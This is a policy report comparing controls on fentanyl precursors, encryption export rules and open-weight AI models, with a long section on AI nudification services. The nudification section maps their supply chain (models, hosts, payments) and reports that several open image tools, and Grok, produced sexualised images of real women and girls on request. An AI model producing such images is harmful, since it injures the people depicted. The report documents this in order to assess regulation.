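Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years to over 70,000 in 2023. They began to fall in mid-2023, and by the end of 2024 the death rate had dropped by more than a third. In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Keith Humphreys and colleagues argued in *Science* that the most likely cause was a sudden shortage of fentanyl, possibly due to Chinese controls on its precursors.

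*Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) describes several kinds of evidence of a fentanyl shortage. The average purity of the fentanyl powder that police seized fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 11% at the end of 2024. Dealers short of a drug often dilute it instead of raising the price, so falling purity can indicate a shortage. The number of seizures also fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, although politicians were still pressing for action against fentanyl.

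Drug users also complained of shortages. On a Reddit forum about fentanyl, the share of discussions containing the word "drought" rose from 0.13% (18 of 13,682) between January 2020 and June 2023 to 3.6% (143 of 3,993) between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Vangelov and Reuter's *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of drug users, but they had no obvious reason to start falsely reporting shortages in July 2023.

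Canada provides the best evidence that the fentanyl shortage began with the precursors. Mexican cartels make most of the fentanyl sold in the United States, while Canadian traffickers import precursors and make their own. Both depend on chemicals from China. If American border enforcement or fighting among the cartels had caused the shortage, it should not have affected Canada, but Canadian opioid deaths also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023.

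The drought's link to Chinese policy is weaker. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate on drug enforcement in November 2023, and China then removed online advertisements for precursors, closed marketplaces and warned chemical companies. But users had been complaining of the drought since July, so the agreement cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it. The DEA reported in 2025 that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled precursors abroad and that Mexican cartels were struggling to get some of them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*.

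The decline has several rival explanations. In *Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain*, Austin, Timbs and Potter (2026) analysed shipping records, seizures and deaths. They attribute a substantial part of the decline to enforcement operations that destabilised the Mexican cartels, alongside any effect of precursor controls. This explanation also implies a supply shock, but one that started further down the chain, and it does not easily explain the decline in Canada.

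Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who study long-term trends in overdose deaths, think a shortage may explain only part of the fall in deaths, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of drug prohibition. They argue that the pandemic pushed deaths above their long-term trend by disrupting treatment, jobs and incomes, and that deaths would have fallen anyway as those pressures eased. The pandemic may also have killed many of the people at greatest risk, leaving fewer to die later. This explanation also fits the Canadian evidence, since the pandemic affected Canada too. Vangelov and colleagues had already considered the end of the pandemic as a cause in their Science paper, and argued that it does not match the timing of the fall.

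Others credit naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, or safer habits among users. Reuter doubts that naloxone could explain so large a decline. He also sees little sign that demand fell, since fentanyl did not become cheaper, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. Neither naloxone nor safer habits would make seized fentanyl less pure, so they could at most have added to the effect of a shortage.

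The length of the decline is hard to explain. Earlier shortages of methamphetamine precursors often ended within two years, and the Cato Institute expects suppliers in India and elsewhere to replace the Chinese ones, or producers to switch to other synthetic opioids. Yet deaths from all drugs fell from 81,313 in 2024 to 69,973 in 2025, according to provisional government figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026). Jennings (2026) reports in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* that deaths fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, although they rose in 430 counties. The Partnership to End Addiction notes that Vangelov and colleagues have no explanation for why the effect has not worn off. A shortage very probably helped to start the decline, but the longer the decline lasts, the more likely it is that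 other causes are contributing.

### Chemicals run out and files do not

A methamphetamine producer uses up precursors with every batch, so once the supplier closes, production can continue only until the stock runs out. Running an open-weight model does not use up the file, so someone who has a copy can keep running it indefinitely.

Partial enforcement also achieves much less against model files than against chemicals. If inspectors prevent 90% of diversion, drug makers have about a tenth as much of the chemical until they find another source. If a government stops 90% of the people who try to copy a model, the other 10% can supply everyone else at almost no cost. The closest equivalent to closing a chemical supplier would be stopping a developer from publishing its next model, which has to happen before the first copy gets out.

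A business that sells AI to the public does need continuing supplies. A website that generates images, for example, needs computing power for every picture (a later section covers the companies that rent it out) and a working payment account for every sale. Cutting off a large supplier of either could therefore cause a sharp fall in the trade, followed by a recovery as sellers found replacements, as happened in California in 1995. The recovery might be quicker for AI, because a seller can move a file to a new host in hours, while a drug maker who loses a supplier may have to learn a new chemical process.

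Limits on each customer's AI use would probably be as weak as pharmacies' limits on cold tablets. The Chinese laboratories that used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers did much the same as the groups that pooled cold tablets. The limits would still stop a casual user with one account, just as the pharmacy rules stopped many people who made methamphetamine at home.

Precursor law also shows that bans on named items can be evaded. Producers have responded to lists of forbidden chemicals by creating "designer precursors", new substances that are not on the list and often have no lawful use. A list of forbidden models would be even easier to evade, since anyone with modest skill can slightly alter a model's weights and rename it. Britain's offence of possessing a generator of child abuse images avoids this problem by covering anything made or adapted for that purpose, but prosecutors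 must then prove the purpose in each case.

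## What does the fight over encryption show?

In the 1990s, people in the United States could use any encryption, but companies could not freely export products containing strong encryption. The rule kept strong encryption out of much ordinary software for years, including software that Americans used domestically. People willing to install a separate program got it anyway, often for free. Governments have since had more success against companies that run encrypted services, because customers depend on the companies' servers.

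### The export rules

Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, so only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments and armies had almost all the good methods. That changed after 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for people who had never met to communicate secretly. By the 1980s, companies wanted encryption to protect their computer networks, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history published by the think tank New America.

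American law classed encryption products as munitions, and exporters needed a State Department licence. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives two reasons for the controls. The government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad because its intelligence agencies intercepted foreign communications. It also wanted to know what companies were developing, and exporters had to explain their products in detail. The United States did not restrict imports of encryption.

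From 1992, companies could export software for the general public from the United States under much lighter rules if its keys were no longer than 40 bits and it prevented users from changing its encryption. The State Department also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where users could plug in their own. Banks could get encryption of any strength for moving money.

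### Why 40 bits was weak

A key of n bits is one of 2ⁿ possible numbers, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion values. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, considered a $400 card with a chip that could test 30 million keys a second. On average it would find a 40-bit key in about five hours, after trying half the possible keys. If the card ran continuously for three years, finding each key would cost eight cents.

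The table applies the same speed to longer keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Average time with one card ($400) | Average time with 25 cards ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 5 hours | 12 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 38 years | 18 months |
| 75 bits | 38 sextillion | 20 million years | 800,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.8 × 10²³ years | 7 × 10²¹ years |

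A richer attacker, such as a company that spent $300,000 on custom chips, could find a 56-bit key in about three hours. Blaze and colleagues therefore recommended keys of at least 75 bits at the time, and 90 bits for information that had to stay secret for 20 years.

Amateurs soon showed that the danger was real. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to read a test order sent to the online shop of Netscape, which made the leading web browser. It took him eight days. In January 1996 an MIT student did the same in eight days with one $83,000 machine.

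Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so companies saved almost nothing by selling weak encryption. They sold it mainly because of the export rules.

### Who got the weak version

Large companies such as Microsoft and Lotus made one version of a product for Americans and a weaker one for export. For many smaller companies, making two versions was too expensive, so they sold the weaker one to Americans too.

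Even Netscape, which had a 128-bit version for Americans, mostly distributed the weak one. It could sell the strong version but could not offer it for download, because foreigners might download it too. In a mailing-list post about Doligez's success, Metzger (1995) claimed that 99% of the public therefore had the export version. He gave no source for the number, but a free download would attract more people than a boxed product. The export rules thus affected Americans, even though Congress had never forbidden them to use any encryption.

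### Programs that spread anyway

In 1991, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave individuals strong encryption for their files and email. People uploaded it only to websites in the United States, but foreign users soon had copies. The government counted posting software online as exporting it, and the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years. It closed the case without charging him, and by then PGP was available worldwide.

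The rules were also hard to apply to published code. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a printed book containing encryption source code but not a floppy disk with the same code. Karn sued, arguing that the restriction violated his right to free speech, but a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he sent the State Department the source code of an encryption method called Snuffle in June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing. Judge Betty Fletcher compared source code to the equations that mathematicians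 use, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She distinguished source code from code that only machines read, so her reasoning would fit model weights poorly. The court also withdrew the opinion later in 1999.

The export rules covered more than sales. They were effective against companies that sold software openly and needed licences for their next product. But Zimmermann had no licence that could be revoked, and stopping him after the first upload would not have recalled the copies of PGP already distributed.

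### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a way to give Americans strong encryption without losing the ability to wiretap them. Manufacturers would put a government-designed microchip, the Clipper chip, into telephones. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies that would release their halves to police with legal authority for a wiretap.

Using the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped the government's promise to buy large numbers of devices would make it standard. AT&T agreed to put it in an encrypted phone. Only two of 320 public comments were favourable, and in a poll 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Companies disliked having a single supplier and expected foreign customers to distrust their products. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys.

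In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T's research laboratories, found that users could bypass the part of the Clipper chip that gave police access and still use its strong encryption. The people with the most reason to avoid a wiretap could therefore have kept their calls private while police could still listen to everyone else's, and the project collapsed.

The government then offered to let companies export stronger encryption products if an approved third party held the keys. Industry and civil liberties groups rejected this too, and in 1997 a group of cryptographers concluded that such systems would be more expensive and less secure for everyone who used them.

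### How long the controls delayed encryption

The National Research Council thought that both sides of the debate over the export rules were partly right. The rules had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption abroad. American companies made over half of the world's sales of information technology, and a study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) found no general-purpose software with encryption from a foreign maker. But foreign companies sold specialised encryption products, and probably hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download one. Major powers designed their own encryption. Few Americans used encryption either, although no rule stopped them, so some of the effect that officials saw abroad was probably due to lack of interest.

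By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products, according to a George Washington University survey that Kehl and colleagues cite. These products were, on average, comparable in quality to American ones. The export rules were now costing American companies sales while keeping little encryption from anyone. An industry-minded study had projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years.

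The government relaxed the rules in steps. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products without a licence. In September 1999 it announced that it would end almost all restrictions on retail products of any key length. The regulations that followed in January 2000 also exempted published source code, which ended the legal uncertainty around programs like PGP. Sanctioned countries and foreign governments still faced restrictions.

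### Weak keys that outlived the rules

When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the browser and the server first agree on an encryption method. Browsers and servers built in the 1990s included export-grade methods so that they could connect to foreign products. Many programmers never removed those methods.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that let someone intercepting a connection force a vulnerable browser to use a 512-bit RSA key. RSA keys protect the exchange of the secret key, and 512 bits was the longest length the lighter export rules had allowed for this purpose. RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above because mathematicians know shortcuts for breaking them. By 2015 a 512-bit key took only hours to break, and the attacker could then steal passwords. The flaw affected connections from Apple and Android devices to hundreds of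 thousands of websites, and possibly millions. In May researchers described Logjam, a similar attack that made connections use weaker, export-grade keys.

Most of the victims had never chosen an export-grade product, and the rules had ended fifteen years earlier. Kehl and colleagues, who oppose restrictions on encryption, blame the decision to split products into domestic and export grades. Careless maintenance was also to blame, since engineers could have deleted the old methods at any time after 2000.

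### Companies that sold phones to criminals

Police have been much more successful against companies that sold encrypted phones to organised crime. Phantom Secure, a Canadian company, removed the camera, microphone and location tracking from BlackBerry phones and sent encrypted messages through its own servers. American prosecutors charged its chief executive, Vincent Ramos, with racketeering conspiracy in 2018. He had told undercover agents posing as drug traffickers that the phones suited their business. He pleaded guilty and received a nine-year prison sentence.

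In 2020 French and Dutch police got into the servers of EncroChat, which had about 60,000 users, and used them to install software that copied messages from users' phones. When the company noticed, it told its customers to throw the phones away. Police had arrested more than 6,500 people as a result by mid-2023. Belgian, Dutch and French police read messages on a larger network, Sky ECC, before closing it in March 2021, and American prosecutors charged its chief executive.

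None of these cases required a ban on strong encryption. Prosecutors had to show that the seller knew who his customers were, and police needed a central server that every phone relied on. A free messaging program with no seller gives prosecutors no such defendant and police no such server.

Much of the displacement was to another seller. Many EncroChat users moved to Sky ECC, and when Sky ECC closed, the number of people using a network called ANOM roughly tripled to about 9,000 within two months. The FBI was secretly running ANOM and reading everything sent on it. These customers had strong reasons to hide and could have installed a free program, but many kept buying a ready-made product from someone who promised it was safe.

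### Apple in the United Kingdom

Apple normally encrypts what people store on its iCloud service but keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can give police the contents when the law requires. At the end of 2022 it began offering an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection (ADP), which keeps the keys for most of this data only on the user's devices, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. Apple then cannot read that data, even if a court orders it to.

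The British government served Apple with a secret technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to maintain its ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP), its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud data, to new users in the United Kingdom. Apple lists ten kinds of data that British users can no longer protect with end-to-end encryption, including device backups, photos and notes. Another 15 kinds, such as saved passwords and health records, remain end-to-end encrypted everywhere, as do iMessage and FaceTime.

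A 1994 American wiretap law took a different approach. It made phone companies responsible for decrypting a customer's calls only if they had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it. Congress explained that a company could offer encryption for which it kept no key, which is how ADP works.

On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the notice exists. The government had argued that even confirming this would harm national security, but the judges replied that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). They did not decide whether the notice is lawful. A hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The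 government reportedly withdrew its first notice and issued a second that applies only to British users.

The restriction has hardly changed since February 2025. New users in Britain still cannot turn on ADP. Existing users must eventually turn it off to keep using iCloud, because Apple cannot do it for them, but Apple had set no deadline by 19 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). So for 21 months the order has affected new users more than existing ones.

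Most British users did not move to another storage service. ADP was optional, and people who had never turned it on lost only the chance to do so. Office Watch, a site about office software, pointed worried readers to Proton Drive and SpiderOak One, foreign storage services that have offered similar encryption for years. There seems to be no public count of how many people switched.

### Defaults and determined users

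The export rules, the Clipper chip and the British notice all concerned the encryption in ordinary products. Most people keep the defaults, so a government that controls the product largely controls how well they are protected. But someone who wants stronger encryption can install PGP or use a foreign service. Alan Davidson, a civil liberties lawyer, told Congress in the late 1990s that criminals and hostile governments could already get the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people still lacked it in the products they used.

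Davidson's point is true of skilled and careful criminals, but the phone cases suggest that many others behave like ordinary customers. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew the police had a way in. The British government also says that Apple has helped police catch criminals for several years, and some of those criminals presumably used standard iCloud. A rule on products can therefore catch a good number of offenders, but it also weakens security for everyone else.

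How much a restriction harms lawful users depends on what the capability is for. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so weakening it harms them directly. A rule against tools for making fake intimate images takes little of value from lawful users. Restricting a general AI model is closer to the encryption case. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against two closed Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. Paying customers lost access, while people running open-weight models were unaffected. *Model Panic*, published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that this helped Chinese open-weight developers.

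### Are open-weight models like encryption or like centrifuges?

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, says that open-weight models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges" because they are files that anyone can copy instantly. Governments have had some success in limiting the spread of centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors and bombs, because they are hard to build and inspectors can find them. Gomes concludes that, since export controls failed to contain encryption, governments should build controls into the chips that run AI models.

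The comparison is right about copying but less so about making and running a model.

| | Encryption program | Open-weight AI model | Centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making another copy | Free and instant | Free, though a large file takes time to download | A factory and special materials |
| Using it | Any computer | One gaming card for a small model, over a terabyte of fast memory for the largest | A large plant and a supply of uranium |
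| Making the first one | One skilled programmer | Tens of firms for the strongest models | Usually a government programme |
| Staying useful | Decades for a good method | Months at the frontier | Wears out |

Gomes is largely right about small models. Someone with a gaming card can run one privately for years, much as a PGP user could encrypt his email. The biggest models are harder to use privately because the user also needs the computing power to run them, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. Anyone could run strong encryption on an ordinary computer in 1996, but few people today can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home.

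Encryption also becomes outdated more slowly than AI. A single release of PGP gave people strong encryption for good, because a well-designed method with a long enough key stays secure for decades. A copied AI model keeps its abilities too, but a regulator worried about newer abilities cares about the next release. Only tens of firms worldwide can make that release, and they need enormous numbers of advanced chips, so in this respect AI is closer to centrifuges than to encryption.

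Commentators disagree about whether chip controls have worked. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on the equipment for making advanced chips still impose real costs and delays, though they can no longer decide which country leads in AI. Another, in Lawfare, argues that three years of tighter controls did not open a lasting gap between the United States and China. It notes that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But most of that usage comes from people who chose a cheap model, so it is weak evidence of how much further ahead Chinese companies would be with unlimited chips.

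Gomes also admits problems with his own proposal. Chips already in use would stay outside the system for years, and smugglers got at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips out of the United States between October 2024 and May 2025. He worries that governments could use controls built into chips to shut down activity they dislike. His proposal would put a monitoring system into hardware that mostly serves lawful customers, as the Clipper chip did for telephones. Unlike the Clipper chip, it would record how much computation someone uses without giving police the content.

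He also treats the 1990s export rules as a plain failure, although they slowed the spread of encryption in ordinary products for several years. American companies dominated the software market then, and foreign products took most of the decade to catch up. An American rule on AI products would slow their spread for less time, because strong Chinese models are already available.

The US government has treated published AI models much as it came to treat published encryption code. A January 2025 export rule restricted the weights of large models but exempted open-weight models, according to *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

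Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies publish model weights for free and sell services around them so that customers become dependent. A government could restrict those services much as Britain restricted Apple's, but a customer with enough computing power could keep running the model without them.

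## What happened when open image models became nudification services?

Nudification services use AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude picture or a pornographic video. They are the most direct test so far of whether governments can control a business after the AI capability behind it has spread. Since 2024, lawsuits, new platform rules and the loss of suppliers have closed some sites and apps, but the biggest sites still get tens of millions of visits a month. Few of these measures required large companies to cut off the nudification services that depend on them. The EU's ban on the services took effect only on 2 December 2026.

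### From a published model to a paying customer

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that Reddit users made dozens of fake nudes of famous women with a face-swapping model in December 2017. The early models took expertise to use and gave uneven results. By 2023, making a fake nude took only an internet connection and one photo, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. That year, girls in at least nine countries discovered that male classmates had made fake nudes of them.

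Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind these images into 11 categories, from training data to payment processors. The table covers the same chain from the point of view of someone who wants to run a service.

| Step | What the operator gets | Typical suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A general ability to make or edit images | Developers of open-weight image models, such as Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen |
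| Specialised variant | Better results for one kind of picture | Volunteers and paid developers on model-sharing sites |
| Hosting | Computing power, and web pages that load quickly | Amazon, Cloudflare, firms that rent access to models |
| Sign-in | Customer accounts without building a login system | Google |
| Payment | Money from strangers | PayPal, Coinbase, Mercuryo, Telegram |
| Advertising and app stores | Customers | Meta, Apple, Google |

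Outsiders can rarely see which model a site uses, so the evidence for the first step is incomplete. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that at least two of the ten most visited sites send customers' photos to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba (Mantzarlis 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). Open tools can also undress people in photos without being modified. The European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman in a photo on a plain request, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. In December 2025 users of X also made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a closed model, but Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, could change it for everyone.

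The specialised variants come from model-sharing sites. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that eight such sites hosted 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertised a use that the sites prohibit or restrict. About 95% were small add-on files that adjust a base model, and about three quarters advertised sexual content. Only 935 were for imitating real people. Two firms that rent access to image models offered 3,930 of the models, so an operator could use them without owning a graphics card.

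Some people make variants on commission. Wang and colleagues traced 668 of the models to one group, which took orders through an online form and had completed 914 commissions. Most of the 668 were for generating pornography or characters from films and games.

Nudification sites usually offer the first few pictures for free and require only an email address to sign up, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026). Indicator reports that the sites then charge a monthly subscription or sell coins that customers exchange for images.

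### How big the business is

In July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 nudification websites by hand for Indicator and inspected their source code. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. The source code shows which companies the sites used, but not how hard those companies would be to replace.

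Several groups have estimated traffic, each with its own list of sites.

| Count | Sites | Visits a month |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2025 | 31 | 21 million |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 10 of the top sites it tracked | More than 10 million |
| Mantzarlis, October 2026 | The 10 most visited | More than 38 million |

404 Media reported the first count. The counts use different lists of sites, so the table isn't evidence that traffic nearly quadrupled in a year. Within Indicator's list, traffic rose 4% in the six months to October 2025, and visits to one of the best-known sites more than doubled. These figures give no sign that the market is shrinking.

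Much of the traffic comes through advertising on mainstream platforms. In autumn 2025 Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudification tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* gives an example of how the services promote themselves, a network of about 45,000 accounts that were very likely automated or fake.

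Estimates of how many people the tools have harmed vary widely. A survey commissioned by UNICEF estimated that there were 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than a third said they were victims, and more than half had used the tools to make at least one image of themselves or someone else, according to *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (Claims Journal, 2026). Other surveys estimated that about 6% of American teenagers had been targeted.

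### San Francisco's lawsuits

In August 2024 the San Francisco city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites. His office was surprised to find that nobody had done so before. By February 2026 he had sued the operators of 22 services, according to Mantzarlis. The city had reached two settlements and expected to win against at least three more defendants because they had not responded. It had served eight defendants with court papers and was still trying to reach another.

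Eleven of the sites Chiu first targeted had shut down, "at least in California". A site can block visitors from one state and keep serving everyone else. Chiu said victims rarely sue because it is almost impossible to work out which website made a particular image, so they usually have no defendant. He also wanted more action from the technology companies that help the trade.

### The Take It Down Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

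MrDeepfakes was one of the largest websites for sharing fake pornography of real people, mostly celebrities. It started a week after Reddit banned a forum for such material in 2018. It shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service.

A week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when victims ask. President Trump signed it on 19 May. The bill and the provider's decision may be connected, but nobody has confirmed this.

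Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied whether these two events reduced the sharing of fake sexual images elsewhere. They collected posts from three forums over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was a section of 4chan, an anonymous message board, where people ask others to make or find sexual images. They called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for fake sexual images, often of girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

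The difficulty is to know how many posts there would have been without the bill and the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimated this with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other sections of the same forum:

expected posts in week t = w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …

The weights are never negative, add up to one, and are chosen so that the weighted average follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. Suppose the best match is 60% of a section with 1,200 posts a week and 40% of one with 700, which gives 1,000. If those sections later have 1,300 and 800 posts, the expected number for the deepfake section is 1,100. If it has 1,500, the estimated effect is 400 posts a week. The comparison sections contained ordinary pornography, which the bill and the closure should not have affected.

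To see whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the one affected. If the deepfake section departs from its prediction more than any of the other 26 sections do, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, which is the chance of it ranking first if the event had no effect.

| Forum | What they counted | Average weekly gap from expected | Rank | p-value |
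|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | Posts in the request section | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A | Posts in the deepfake section | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B | Posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B | Newly active contributors to those posts | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B | Posts tagged as fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
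| Website B | Posts tagged as celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven series rose above the expected level, and two showed no significant change. Website A's deepfake section had 737 more posts a week than expected, about half its average of roughly 1,500 over the whole study. The increase was about a third of the section's usual volume on 4chan and about a ninth on Website B.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the bill and the closure moved activity to other forums without reducing it. They compare this with 2018, when two large American sex advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against them, and advertising on offshore sites grew within months.

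The evidence that the sharing of fake images did not collapse is convincing, but it is less clear that the bill and the closure caused the increases. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required websites to complete a risk assessment by 16 March. Rerunning the calculation from that date gave almost the same gap, 763 posts a week, so the method cannot separate the effects of the two laws. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, and the comparison there used only ten sections, so its p-value could not have been lower than 0.10.

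Another weakness of the comparison sections is that AI image tools improved throughout 2025, which would have increased posting in AI sections but had little effect on ordinary pornography. Some of the rise could have happened anyway. Website B's AI tag also covers pictures of people who do not exist. Since the researchers did not follow individual users, they cannot show that anyone moved from MrDeepfakes to the other sites.

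The study's data also end nearly eight months before 19 May 2026, when the law came fully into force and platforms had to start removing images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on any of the forums. The duty will probably affect the sites unevenly. Website B already seems to honour most removal requests, while Website A ignores them and has hosting and registration records that point to Belize. On 4chan, most posts disappear within days, before anyone could act on a complaint.

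American regulators have since used the Act against nudification services themselves. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to 12 nudification websites and accused them of failing to give victims a way to request removal. A site could meet that demand by adding a request form and still sell fake nudes.

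### Models that Civitai removed

Civitai, a large website for sharing image models, faced years of criticism for hosting models that people used to make sexual images of real people. It adopted stricter rules on 23 April 2025. The next month it lost its mainstream card processing and turned to cryptocurrency.

The day after the rule change, thousands of Civitai's models appeared on another site, which indexes models from many sources and publishes no content rules. Wang and colleagues found 997 models there that Civitai had removed but anyone could still download in 2026, 12% of the models they identified on the site.

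What Wang and colleagues call a rapid migration looks more like a bulk backup. Every model they found on the archive was a copy from somewhere else, and the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Most developers apparently stayed where they were while someone copied their work in case it disappeared. These numbers are also a poor measure of nudification in particular, because they include models for drawing copyrighted characters and count each version of a model separately.

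The archive also depends on a chokepoint, Hugging Face. The archive holds mostly links, and Wang and colleagues found copies of about a quarter of the models they identified there stored on Hugging Face. Just 424 accounts had uploaded those files. Most of the folders had no description, which makes them harder for moderators to notice, and Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users. The company could delete the files and close the accounts if it decided to or had to. The uploaders could then move the files elsewhere, as they did after Civitai's change, but they would need another host willing to store very large files for free.

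### App stores

Apple and Google prohibit nudification apps, and for a while the bans seemed to work. In November 2025 the Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) found no apps in either store made specifically for creating nudes, but Google's search engine led directly to pages that listed and promoted nudification websites.

But many ordinary-looking apps could also make fake nudes. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping photo apps and found that 109 could do so, according to Indicator. In July 2026 Chiu sent Apple and Google formal demands to stop offering 13 nudification and face-swapping apps. According to iGeeksBlog's *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*, Apple removed three of the eight that were in its store.

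The most thorough test of the stores is *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), published on 19 October by the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Its researchers created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair. They searched for 14 terms, from blunt words for nudification to ordinary ones such as "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 apps that each search returned, using AI-generated photos of women who do not exist.

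Both stores blocked the most obvious search terms, but the accounts could download 135 apps that undressed the women or put them into pornographic scenes. With parental controls on, the Apple account got 24 of them and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). The controls did little because both stores rely on developers' own descriptions to set age ratings. Apps that Apple and Google later removed kept working on the test phones, so the removals stopped only new downloads.

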